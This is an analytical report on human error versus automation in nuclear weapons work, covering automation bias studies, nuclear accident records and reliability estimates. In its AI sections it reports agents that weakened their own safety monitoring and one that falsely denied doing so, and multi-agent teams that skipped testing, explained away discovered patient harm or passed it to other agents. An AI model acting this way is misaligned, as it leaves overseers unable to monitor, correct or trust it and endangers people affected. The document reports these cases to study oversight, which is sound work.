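Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her paper is a short review and argument, not an experiment, and it covers one way of using automation. The Patriot fits it closely, as does the Minuteman test that stopped in 2014 and left a maintenance team with a fault that the equipment could not resolve.

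Auto GCAS avoids nearly all of this by reversing the roles. The pilot flies and stays in practice, and the system intervenes only in the rare moments when the pilot has failed. Nobody has to monitor it or take over from it at short notice. Because it corrects human error instead of replacing the human, advocates can cite it as evidence for automated backstops, but it is much weaker evidence for automated operators.

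### Experiments on automation bias

People show automation bias when they act on a machine's bad advice or fail to act because it raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes this bias from cases where an organisation orders its staff to trust a system more than it deserves. By that standard, the trust shown by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came at least partly from Army policy rather than their own psychology.

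The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and her co-authors write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. Ding blames confusing displays and describes evidence that the computer had reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft, which was descending. If Ding is right, some of the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

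*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

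In most rounds, participants then got advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. The control rounds had no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After adjustment for other factors, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it, while those with more knowledge learn its limits.

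The experiment is better evidence of how much people rely on machines than of how often they rely on them wrongly. Its main measure was switching, which includes switching to the right answer. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

The 2026 follow-up by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent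 after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

That is encouraging for efforts to reduce automation bias through training, but the study cannot show that training was the cause. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, differed from them in many other ways, and did much better in practice, getting 77 percent right against the public's 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for these differences. The cadets were also looking at pictures for course credit, which is very different from being in a crew that may have a missile coming at it.

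Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is doubtful. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 516 rounds, and there were only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them). The analysis therefore seems to cover nearly all the easier AI rounds, including those in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This problem does not affect the comparison of bad advice, because a participant could switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

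### What separates the two systems

Five differences between the Auto GCAS and the Patriot help explain why one has done so much better. The same conditions can be applied to three kinds of nuclear work:

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Patriot, 2003 | Weapon custody | Maintenance | Attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear criterion | Yes | No | Yes | For measurements, less for diagnosis | No |
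| Reliable ground truth | Yes, a terrain map | Often missing | Yes, if someone looks | Usually | Not in time |
| No adversary | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Frequent real use | Every flight | Many aircraft, few enemy missiles | Every move | Daily | Many alarms, no attacks |
| Harmless default | Usually | No | Usually | Often | Depends on war plans |

A *clear criterion* means that designers can state exactly what the machine should detect. A ground-collision system has one, because it should detect a flight path that meets the ground. Patriot has to identify an enemy missile by a list of signs that a friendly aircraft may share. *Ground truth* is the correct answer against which people can check the machine. Maps record the fixed positions of mountains, but no map shows which aircraft have a broken IFF.

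An *adversary* can study a machine and try to fool it. Iraq did not cause either shootdown by deception, so this condition explains less about 2003 than one might expect. The threat of attack still mattered, because it meant the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not safely wait.

*Frequent real use* exposes faults, but this helps only if the organisation acts on them. The Patriot constantly tracked friendly aircraft, and people had noticed its problems long before the war. A *harmless default* is something safe the machine can do when the situation is uncertain. If a ground-collision avoidance system pulls up needlessly, it may spoil a pilot's attack run, but it rarely does worse. The Patriot had no harmless default, because both firing and holding fire could kill people.

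Two cases are too few to prove which of the five conditions matters most. The harmless default is probably the best candidate, because it limits the damage when the other four fail.

### Custody, maintenance and warning

Among nuclear weapons operations, custody most resembles ground-collision avoidance. Minot needed software that blocked the release from storage of any pylon listed as nuclear. Like ground-collision avoidance, such software would intervene only when the handlers were about to make the error. Blocking a release would cause a delay, which is usually harmless in peacetime, but not if a war has begun and the weapons are needed.

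A record of which missiles carry warheads is harder to keep accurate than the F-16's terrain map, because a missile's contents change whenever technicians remove a warhead. The record can go out of date, so a radiation detector would have to check it. Letting the crew override the software is also riskier than in the F-16. A conscious pilot can see the ground and has every reason to avoid it, whereas the handlers at Minot were sure that their load was inert and would probably have overridden the software. Someone outside the team would therefore have to approve any override.

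Some maintenance tasks meet the conditions. A sensor can compare a pressure or a vapour level with a fixed limit thousands of times a day, and technicians can check the sensor. Stopping work is also a safe default as long as nothing has gone wrong. At Damascus, a machine with a rule to stop when in doubt would have been useful at 6 p.m., before the socket fell. It would have been of little help at midnight, because leaving the silo alone let fuel vapour build up, while switching on a fan might have ignited it.

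Attack warning meets the conditions least well. An attack is rarer than an Iraqi missile was in 2003, so false reports are a more severe problem. The Patriot had nine real missiles to find, but none of the thousands of American missile display conferences in 1979 and early 1980 concerned a real attack. A machine that announced an attack during any of them would have been wrong. Some smaller tasks within warning, such as checking whether a message matches the sensor data behind it, do meet most of the conditions.

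Governments can influence the default, because it depends on their war plans as well as on software. If enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack, leaders can treat every warning as doubtful and wait, and a false alarm does little harm. The Soviet procedure Petrov worked under took roughly this approach. If the plan is to launch before the incoming missiles land, waiting may mean losing the weapons, so the default is no longer harmless. Bainbridge thought that industrial processes that can fail within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond, need a reliable automatic response. If no one can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

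## How AI systems fail at checking and reporting

Unlike Auto GCAS and the Patriot, the AI models that militaries are now adopting learn from data and can read a cargo list, draft a report or inspect a photograph. Much of the work of guarding and tracking nuclear weapons consists of such tasks. Evidence from 2026 suggests that these models skip checks and give false accounts of their work. Without these failures, they would have a clear advantage over the crews at Minot and Malmstrom.

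### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's sources described:

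1. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, to an AI chatbot.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts, and it misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went round the military.
4. Aircraft took off, and armed troops prepared to board the ship.
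5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

The account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot confused two similar kinds of machinery or made something up.

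Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as using it to identify the cargo. A reader might have questioned the source of a chatbot's raw answer, but the formatted version looked like any other intelligence report. In June 1980, by contrast, the false numbers on the warning displays looked absurd, which helped officers doubt them.

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's story does not explain how the officials discovered the error. The process may have worked as intended, because a rule required someone to examine the sources before any boarding, or they may have been lucky that an official happened to be suspicious. CNN also reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The next false report might therefore reach people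 who check less.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias, but people also make this kind of error without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Global Times' *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) reports an objection on Chinese social media that the US military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. The state-run newspaper adds that the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist and wrongly bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, both without AI.

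That objection is fair, because nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts wrote with AI that spring, or how many of those were wrong. The case therefore can't show that AI made analysts worse. It does show that an AI system can misjudge the contents of a container and that several people can miss the error, as people did with the helicopter battery shipment to Taiwan.

On 28 February, in the same war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. Keating writes that the cause was probably outdated data in the military's AI targeting system, though questions remain about the system's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that it is unclear whether anyone used an optional vetting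 step. The system's maker has since modified it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. An automated inventory at Minot would have been just as vulnerable to an outdated record.

### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

Reading a label on a missile is much simpler than judging a ship's cargo. One might expect a model that can solve hard mathematical problems to do it perfectly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of expectation at Google in *Humanity’s First Exam*, giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

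The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4, and one weaker model scored 18.6. The top five all scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to do these tasks but did not do them every time.

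These scores presumably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers did not choose questions at random. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions where a failure would look absurd.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests only visual perception, no model scored above 27.5 percent on counting or 45.3 percent on recognising text. A large printed label is probably easier to read than most of the test's images. Still, the check that the crews at Minot skipped was visual, and current models are least dependable at visual tasks.

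Small changes in wording can also make a model fail. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes giving models the same questions in several forms. On a set of school mathematics problems, the median model got about 94 percent right in the original wording. But it got 18 percent of those solved problems wrong in at least one other wording. An inspector who tested the model once on each problem would not have noticed this inconsistency.

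### A 97 percent check on a bomber

Suppose Minot had installed a camera with software that read the payload label on every missile. Suppose also, as an invented example, that it read 97 percent of labels correctly and that its errors were independent. It would almost certainly have caught the warheads on pylon G2203, because one correct reading out of six would have been enough to stop the move, and the chance of misreading all six would have been less than one in a billion. Even a mediocre system can outperform a good crew if it checks every missile and the crew skips the check.

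Each bomber was supposed to carry twelve inert missiles. With a 3 percent chance of misreading each one as nuclear, the software would have raised a false alarm on about 31 percent of correct loads. Handlers used to overriding these alarms might then have overridden the one for G2203 too. To keep false alarms below one load in 100, the software would have to misread fewer than about one inert missile in 1,200, which is about 36 times fewer errors than it would make at 97 percent accuracy.

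The average also doesn't show whether a machine's errors are random. If it misreads 3 percent of labels at random, a second reading will usually correct the error, and both readings will be wrong only about nine times in 10,000. If it always misreads the same 3 percent, perhaps those in bright glare, a second reading won't help. Since all the missiles on a pylon hang in much the same light, the machine could miss six warheads at once. Only repeated tests under varied conditions would show which kind of error a machine makes.

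For a custody check, a machine whose errors are consistent and well understood may be better than one that is slightly more accurate on average. If engineers know that the camera misreads labels in glare, they can add a shade or have a person check the missiles affected. They can't do that for a model that reads one label correctly and fails on another that looks nearly the same to a human.

### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

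Adding more checkers to make up for an unreliable one can fail with AI agents much as it did at Minot. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a file editor, to work through a task in many steps with little supervision.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare single agents with teams running on the same model. In their main task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent did the whole job, while in a team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget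 and saving more lives.

The teams' software caught far fewer cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

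To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When teams did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agents' software caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than the teams' software. Once the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to about 4 points. Such an adjustment can't prove that skipped tests caused the missed cases, and in the news task the same behaviours explained much less of the difference.

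Many obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, helped much more. It raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though the effect was uneven on two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote for everyone, which raised the share by about 32 points.

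The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but appointing an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

A team's low sepsis score may partly reflect the weight it gave to cost rather than a lack of competence, since software that treated every patient would catch every case but ignore the budget. But nuclear organisations face similar conflicts, such as between a thorough check and a punctual take-off. A military that replaced Minot's four checks with four AI agents would have some reason to put one of them in charge of the final result. It would also have to test this arrangement on its own system, because the study covered models from only one company.

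### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

AI agents may overlook dangers outside their assigned task if they keep strictly to it, and can create dangers if they interpret it too broadly. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class these incidents among its most severe. The reason for the behaviour is still unknown, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

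The nearest human equivalent is a violation, such as the skipped payload checks at Minot. But if the agents really took their instructions as permission, they did not knowingly break a rule, so their error was closer to a mistake.

The false denial may matter more for nuclear work than the original act. Investigators reconstructed the events at Minot partly by asking people what they had done, and the answers conflicted. Software has an advantage because it can keep a complete log. But the log must be stored where the agent can't alter it, and investigators should not accept the agent's own summary in its place.

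### The case for the machines

Nobody built or certified these systems to handle nuclear weapons. According to Global Times, people familiar with the military's AI tools told CNN that the tool in the ship case was probably a commercial model under another name. A purpose-built system could be much narrower. Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks, for example, judges an object by its speed, shape and altitude. Engineers can test such a system on its one task far more thoroughly than anyone can test a chatbot on everything an analyst might ask. But certification would not necessarily keep general tools out of nuclear work, because an analyst can put a chatbot's answer into a report that other people act on.

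Models also improve quickly. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions. Its creators once reported that ordinary people beat every model on it, but they have since crossed out that claim. The sample of only nine people averaged 83.7 percent, so humans also get easy questions wrong. But progress on such tests does not guarantee progress on every failure, as shown by the 59-point gap for Anthropic's most capable model in the sepsis task.

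Software does not get tired, but this removes only one source of inconsistency. The advantage matters most in dull work, where people drift into shortcuts. A camera reads the thousandth label the same way it read the first, whereas the airmen at Damascus dropped a socket at the end of a 16-hour day. But the models in Kelly and colleagues' test still gave both right and wrong answers to nearly identical questions.

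### How to test a machine against a crew

None of these studies compared an AI system with a trained nuclear crew, and a chatbot's failures are weak evidence of how a certified system would perform. In a convincing trial of a custody check, an independent team would, without warning anyone, place dummy missiles marked as real warheads in loads that were supposed to be inert. The team would vary the light, the angle and the condition of the labels, and repeat each arrangement several times. It would count missed warheads and false alarms separately, because a machine could avoid missing any warheads by stopping every load.

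The trial would need to test a crew alone, the machine alone, and a crew using the machine. The third arrangement matters most if people will stay in the process, because they may check less carefully when they use the machine.

Testing could reveal large differences quickly. If crews missed one planted warhead in 100 and the machine missed one in 1,000, a thousand trials of each would produce about ten misses by the crews and one by the machine. But to be 95 percent confident that a machine misses fewer than one warhead in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Software can process that many recorded images in a day. Live trials would take much longer, but they are the only way to find out what happens when the lens is dirty or a handler is in a hurry.

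The trial's result would apply only to the model version tested. If the supplier replaced that model with a more capable one, the testers would have to repeat the trial, because Srinivasan and colleagues found that greater capability did not reliably make a team safer.

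## What the record says about how often people fail

Nobody has published a trial in which investigators planted dummy warheads among a nuclear crew's loads and counted how many the crew missed. Anyone who claims that a machine would fail less often than people therefore has to take the human failure rate from history. The historical record contains many failures, but calculating a rate from them is difficult.

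### The cases side by side

| Case | Initiating failure | Type of error | Latent condition | What stopped it | Would automation have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Wing broke in flight | None identified | Safety modification not yet fitted | Arm/safe switch, and luck | No |
| Damascus, 1980 | Dropped socket | Slip, probably after a violation | Liquid fuel below a work platform | Nothing, though the warhead did not detonate | Hardly; solid fuel would have |
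| Minot, 2007 | Uncorrected schedule | Slip, then violations | Warheads stored beside dummies, poorly marked | A crew's routine check | Very probably |
| Malmstrom, 2011–13 | Shared test answers | Violation | Promotion tied to perfect scores | An unrelated drug inquiry | The method, but not the motive |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Unknown | Testing on the live system | Officers who checked the sensors | No, but a simple rule could have flagged it |
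| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | None by an operator | Line checks in the format of a warning | Officers who checked the sensors | No, but a simple rule could have flagged it |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight mistaken for launches | None by an operator | Software that did not filter reflections | Petrov, with a slow procedure behind him | Possibly |

Human error clearly started three of these seven events (Damascus, Minot and Malmstrom) and may have started the November 1979 alarm. People also recognised the problem in four of the seven (Minot and the three false warnings). Minot is the only case that fairly simple automation would very probably have prevented.

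These numbers do not give a reliable failure rate. The cases are famous because they were frightening, embarrassing or unusually well documented, so they are a bad sample of ordinary nuclear work. Calculating a rate would require a fuller count of failures and a count of the occasions on which people could have failed.

### The official list of 32

The best-known count is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. It describes 32 accidents, which the military calls "Broken Arrows". To qualify, an unexpected event has to involve at least one of the following:

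- an accidental or unauthorised launch or firing that could start a war
- a nuclear detonation
- a fire or non-nuclear explosion in a weapon or a radioactive part of one
- radioactive contamination
- the theft, loss or jettisoning of a weapon or a radioactive part of one
- a danger to the public, "actual or implied"

Of the 32 accidents, 27 involved aircraft, and all but one, at Damascus, had happened by the spring of 1968. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on alert that year. Crews are unlikely to have become far more careful at the same time, so the number of accidents partly reflects how much dangerous work people were doing.

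Only two cases in the table, Goldsboro and Damascus, are on the list. The false warnings damaged no weapon, and the other American cases came after 1980. Minot might not have qualified even if it had happened earlier. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear weapons accidents, said in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023) that Minot technically wasn't an accident, though it was certainly a dangerous mistake.

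The official number of accidents has also changed with the definition of an accident. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the Pentagon listed 17 accidents in 1968, 27 in 1977 and later 32. The researchers who compiled the last list applied the 1980 definitions to earlier events and dropped two that had been on the 1968 list. In one of these, a warhead came off a Navy missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Department of Defense reclassified this as a "significant incident".

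Maggelet and Oskins prefer the military's 1957 definition, which included major mechanical damage to a weapon, and count about 66 American accidents. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) cites a Newsweek report that when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he learned of more than 60 accidents since the Second World War. The official list has 21 up to that point, including Goldsboro.

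Two nearly identical fires make it hard to accept the Pentagon's view that it was "possible but not likely" that its accident list had missed an early case. In January 1959, at a base in the Pacific, the fuel tanks of an F-100 fighter fell off and caught fire when someone pressed the starter button. The list includes that accident, although the bomb on the aircraft had no nuclear capsule (the removable core of fissile material). Schlosser describes the same thing happening two years later at Lakenheath in England, where flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb before firefighters put them out. The list omits that fire, and he says that the American and British governments both denied it had happened.

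### A thousand smaller events

Schlosser also obtained the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a secret military compilation covering July 1957 to March 1967. By his count it contains about 1,000 events, or roughly two a week, while the official list has 21 for the same period. Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two of Sandia's leading safety engineers, had not seen the document until he showed it to them.

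Many of the events are trivial, and some involved training weapons that could not explode. But they come closer to everyday work than the famous accidents do:

- A crew member at the end of a 22-hour mission reached for the lever that worked the bomb-bay doors, hit the bomb release instead and dropped a hydrogen bomb.
- A man inspecting the arming wires of an inert bomb slipped with the ring in his hand and pulled them out. The firing sequence began, and his attempt to undo the damage made the detonator circuits fire.
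- A crew unloading a training bomb left its arming wires attached to the aircraft, so lowering the bomb started its firing sequence. Others had reported very similar accidents on three occasions.
- Technicians plugged a test cable into the wrong socket and fired some of a warhead section's batteries.
- A crew loading a live bomb used a lug that was too long and crushed a detonator as they screwed it down.

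Roughly a quarter of the first 43 accidents in the document clearly began with a slip or mistake of this kind. Many other entries give no cause, so the true share could be much higher. Even an exact share would not give a failure rate, because people could cause a quarter of accidents whether they fail once in a hundred jobs or once in a million.

The public summaries can also omit human error. The Department of Defense writes that a bomb dropped from a B-36 near Kirtland Air Force Base in May 1957 while someone was removing a locking pin. A table in Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a classified report from October 1961, attributes the drop to human error because a crew member had touched an exposed release cable. Sandia also blamed human error for the bomb that fell on South Carolina in March 1958, which the public summary describes only as an accidental release. Its table includes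 three accidental releases, in Alaska, Maine and California, that are not on the official list.

### The missing denominators

Calculating error rates would require knowing how often crews moved weapons, how many maintenance jobs technicians did, and how many hours crews spent on alert. If crews dropped ten weapons in a year while loading 1,000, the rate would be an alarming one in 100, but if they had loaded 100,000, it would be one in 10,000, and it might be hard to build a machine that does better.

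None of these accident lists contains such figures. The Center for Defense Information wrote in 1981 that hundreds of nuclear convoys travelled millions of miles on American roads each year, but "hundreds" and "millions" are too vague to calculate an accident rate from. In 1961 the Sandia Corporation had asked the armed services to gather "exposure" data, meaning records of how often weapons were in situations where something could go wrong, and to index them centrally with the accidents. If the military ever did this, it has not published the result.

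The count of errors is unreliable too. According to Sandia, the services had no formal procedure for reporting accidents before 1958. Even afterwards, a mistake that did no visible damage could easily go unrecorded. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he saw handlers pull the arming wires out of an atomic bomb while unloading it, which started the arming sequence. If Agnew had not been there, probably nobody outside the base would have heard about it.

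Other events remain secret. The Department of Defense normally refuses to confirm where nuclear weapons are, and it withholds the locations of most overseas accidents. For one accident in the Atlantic in 1968, it states only that the details remain classified. The people who write the reports may also have reasons to conceal failures, as the false test scores at Malmstrom showed.

These problems mostly make people look more reliable than they were. Another bias makes them look less reliable, because organisations record errors that cause harm far more often than errors that someone corrects. If a technician notices that a colleague has picked up the wrong cable, there is usually nothing to report. The crew at Barksdale is remembered for looking through a missile's window and finding a warhead, but nobody has counted the earlier occasions when a crew looked and stopped a mistake before it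 mattered. Missile warning is a partial exception, since NORAD counted the conferences in which officers considered an alarm and dismissed it.

Supporters of a new machine often keep a record of its successes. Anyone who compared the number of pilots saved by the F-16's ground-collision system with a list of nuclear accidents would be comparing a machine's successes with people's failures.

### Other nuclear states

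The record is much thinner outside the United States. Maggelet and Oskins count six accidents with Soviet weapons, four of them in submarines. One was the loss of K-219 in the Atlantic in October 1986. Seawater leaked into a missile tube and reacted with the liquid propellant, a hazard much the same as at Damascus. The reaction caused an explosion, and the submarine sank three days later with its missiles aboard.

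One count includes no accidents with British weapons, but this depends on its definition of an accident. In January 1987 a Royal Air Force lorry carrying nuclear bombs slid off an icy road in Wiltshire and rolled onto its side. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both of a type that carries nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. The public record contains almost nothing on China, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Schlosser suggests using a country's rate of industrial accidents as a rough guide to how well it handles nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable way to guess which countries to worry about, but it can't provide an accident rate for nuclear weapons.

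The best-documented recent case from another nuclear state is the Indian Air Force's accidental launch of a conventional missile on 9 March 2022. The missile, a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force announced that an inquiry had found departures from standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed three officers. The Air Force later told a court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box. A researcher compiling a database would have recorded the incident as a machine failure in April 2022 but as a human error in September.

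India's accidental missile launch could defensibly be labeled either human error or a design failure. Someone apparently left a connector in place, which allowed the launcher to fire a missile in peacetime. Engineers could have fitted an interlock, a device that blocks a launch until the crew completes a separate step. If India responded only by dismissing the officers, the next crew to forget a connector might launch another missile.

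### What zero detonations can prove

*A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) starts from the fact that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite many close calls. Secrecy hardly affects this count, because a detonation would be very hard to hide.

It is tempting to conclude that the risk must be tiny. Suppose that all 32 accidents on the official list had the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear detonation, and that they were independent of one another. The chance of getting through all of them without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)³². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of *p* that the record allows at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

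(1 − *p*)³² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 9 percent per accident. The true figure could be far lower, but even with a 2 percent risk per accident, the chance of a clean record would have been slightly better than one in two.

This calculation rests on doubtful assumptions, including that the accidents were alike. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear detonation, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear capsule. Dropping those 16 raises the limit to about 17 percent. The limit falls to 4.4 percent with the 66 accidents that Maggelet and Oskins count, and to about 0.3 percent with the 1,000 events in the military's compilation. It therefore varies more than fiftyfold depending only on which events are counted.

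The accidents were also not independent. Many of the bombs shared the same types of switch, so a hidden flaw in one type would have raised the risk in several accidents at once. Engineers also changed the weapons after accidents, so the 1950s record describes designs that no longer exist. This probably makes the old figures too pessimistic for modern weapons, but it also leaves few accidents from which to judge them.

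In *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), Drell, Foster and Townes reported to Congress that the danger of an unintended detonation was greater for some warheads in the stockpile than experts had believed. New three-dimensional computer simulations had shown the older two-dimensional ones to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. The number of accidental detonations was zero both before and after this discovery, so the record gave no indication that the estimated risk had risen.

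Nobody can confirm that a risk is as small as the official one-in-a-million standard, so Drell and colleagues wanted engineers to find the largest dangers and design them out.

The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation reflects the weapons' design, the crews' behaviour and luck. If crews had made twice as many errors with bombs that had no core, there would still have been no nuclear detonations. The clean record therefore can't help defenders of the current system show that its operators are reliable, or advocates of automation show that machines would do better.

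### Estimating errors one step at a time

When nobody has counted failures in a whole job, analysts can break the job into steps and estimate the chance of an error at each one, a method called *human reliability analysis*. Its standard early text is the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia published in 1983 for the regulator of American nuclear power plants. The Sandia Corporation had called human behaviour "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety" in 1961.

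Swain and Guttmann give a basic probability for each type of error. These are some examples:

| Error | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Skipping an item on a short checklist while ticking items off | 1 in 1,000 |
| Skipping an item on a long list without ticking items off | 1 in 100 |
| Choosing the wrong control from a similar-looking group with labels | 3 in 1,000 |
| Missing someone else's error during a routine check with written instructions | 1 in 10 |
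| Failing to use a written maintenance procedure | 3 in 10 |
| Failing to use a checklist properly | 1 in 2 |

The analyst then adjusts the figures for the conditions. For a skilled person following steps, the chance of error doubles when the workload is heavy or so low that it causes boredom, and extreme stress multiplies it by five. For someone who has to diagnose a problem under extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann suggest an error rate of about one in four, whatever the task.

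The last two rows of the table concern the behaviour that failed at Damascus and Minot. On these estimates, people are hundreds of times more likely to skip a procedure than to make a slip while following it properly. If that is roughly right for nuclear weapons work, a machine that makes people follow the procedure would do much more good than one that performs each step slightly more accurately.

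Reese lists among the military's safeguards a "two-man" or "no lone zone" rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The value of the second person depends on whether that person really checks the work. Swain and Guttmann's handbook models this as *dependence*. If a checker working independently would miss an error with probability *N*, then under high dependence the probability rises to (1 + *N*)/2 when the previous person has missed it.

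Minot's four payload checks show the effect of dependence between checks. Suppose each check alone would miss a warhead one time in ten. If the checks were independent, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. Under high dependence, each check after the first has a 55 percent chance of missing the warhead if the previous check missed it, so all four would miss it about one time in 60 (0.1 × 0.55³). That is more than 160 times as often, with no change in the checkers' basic skill, because each relies on the one before.

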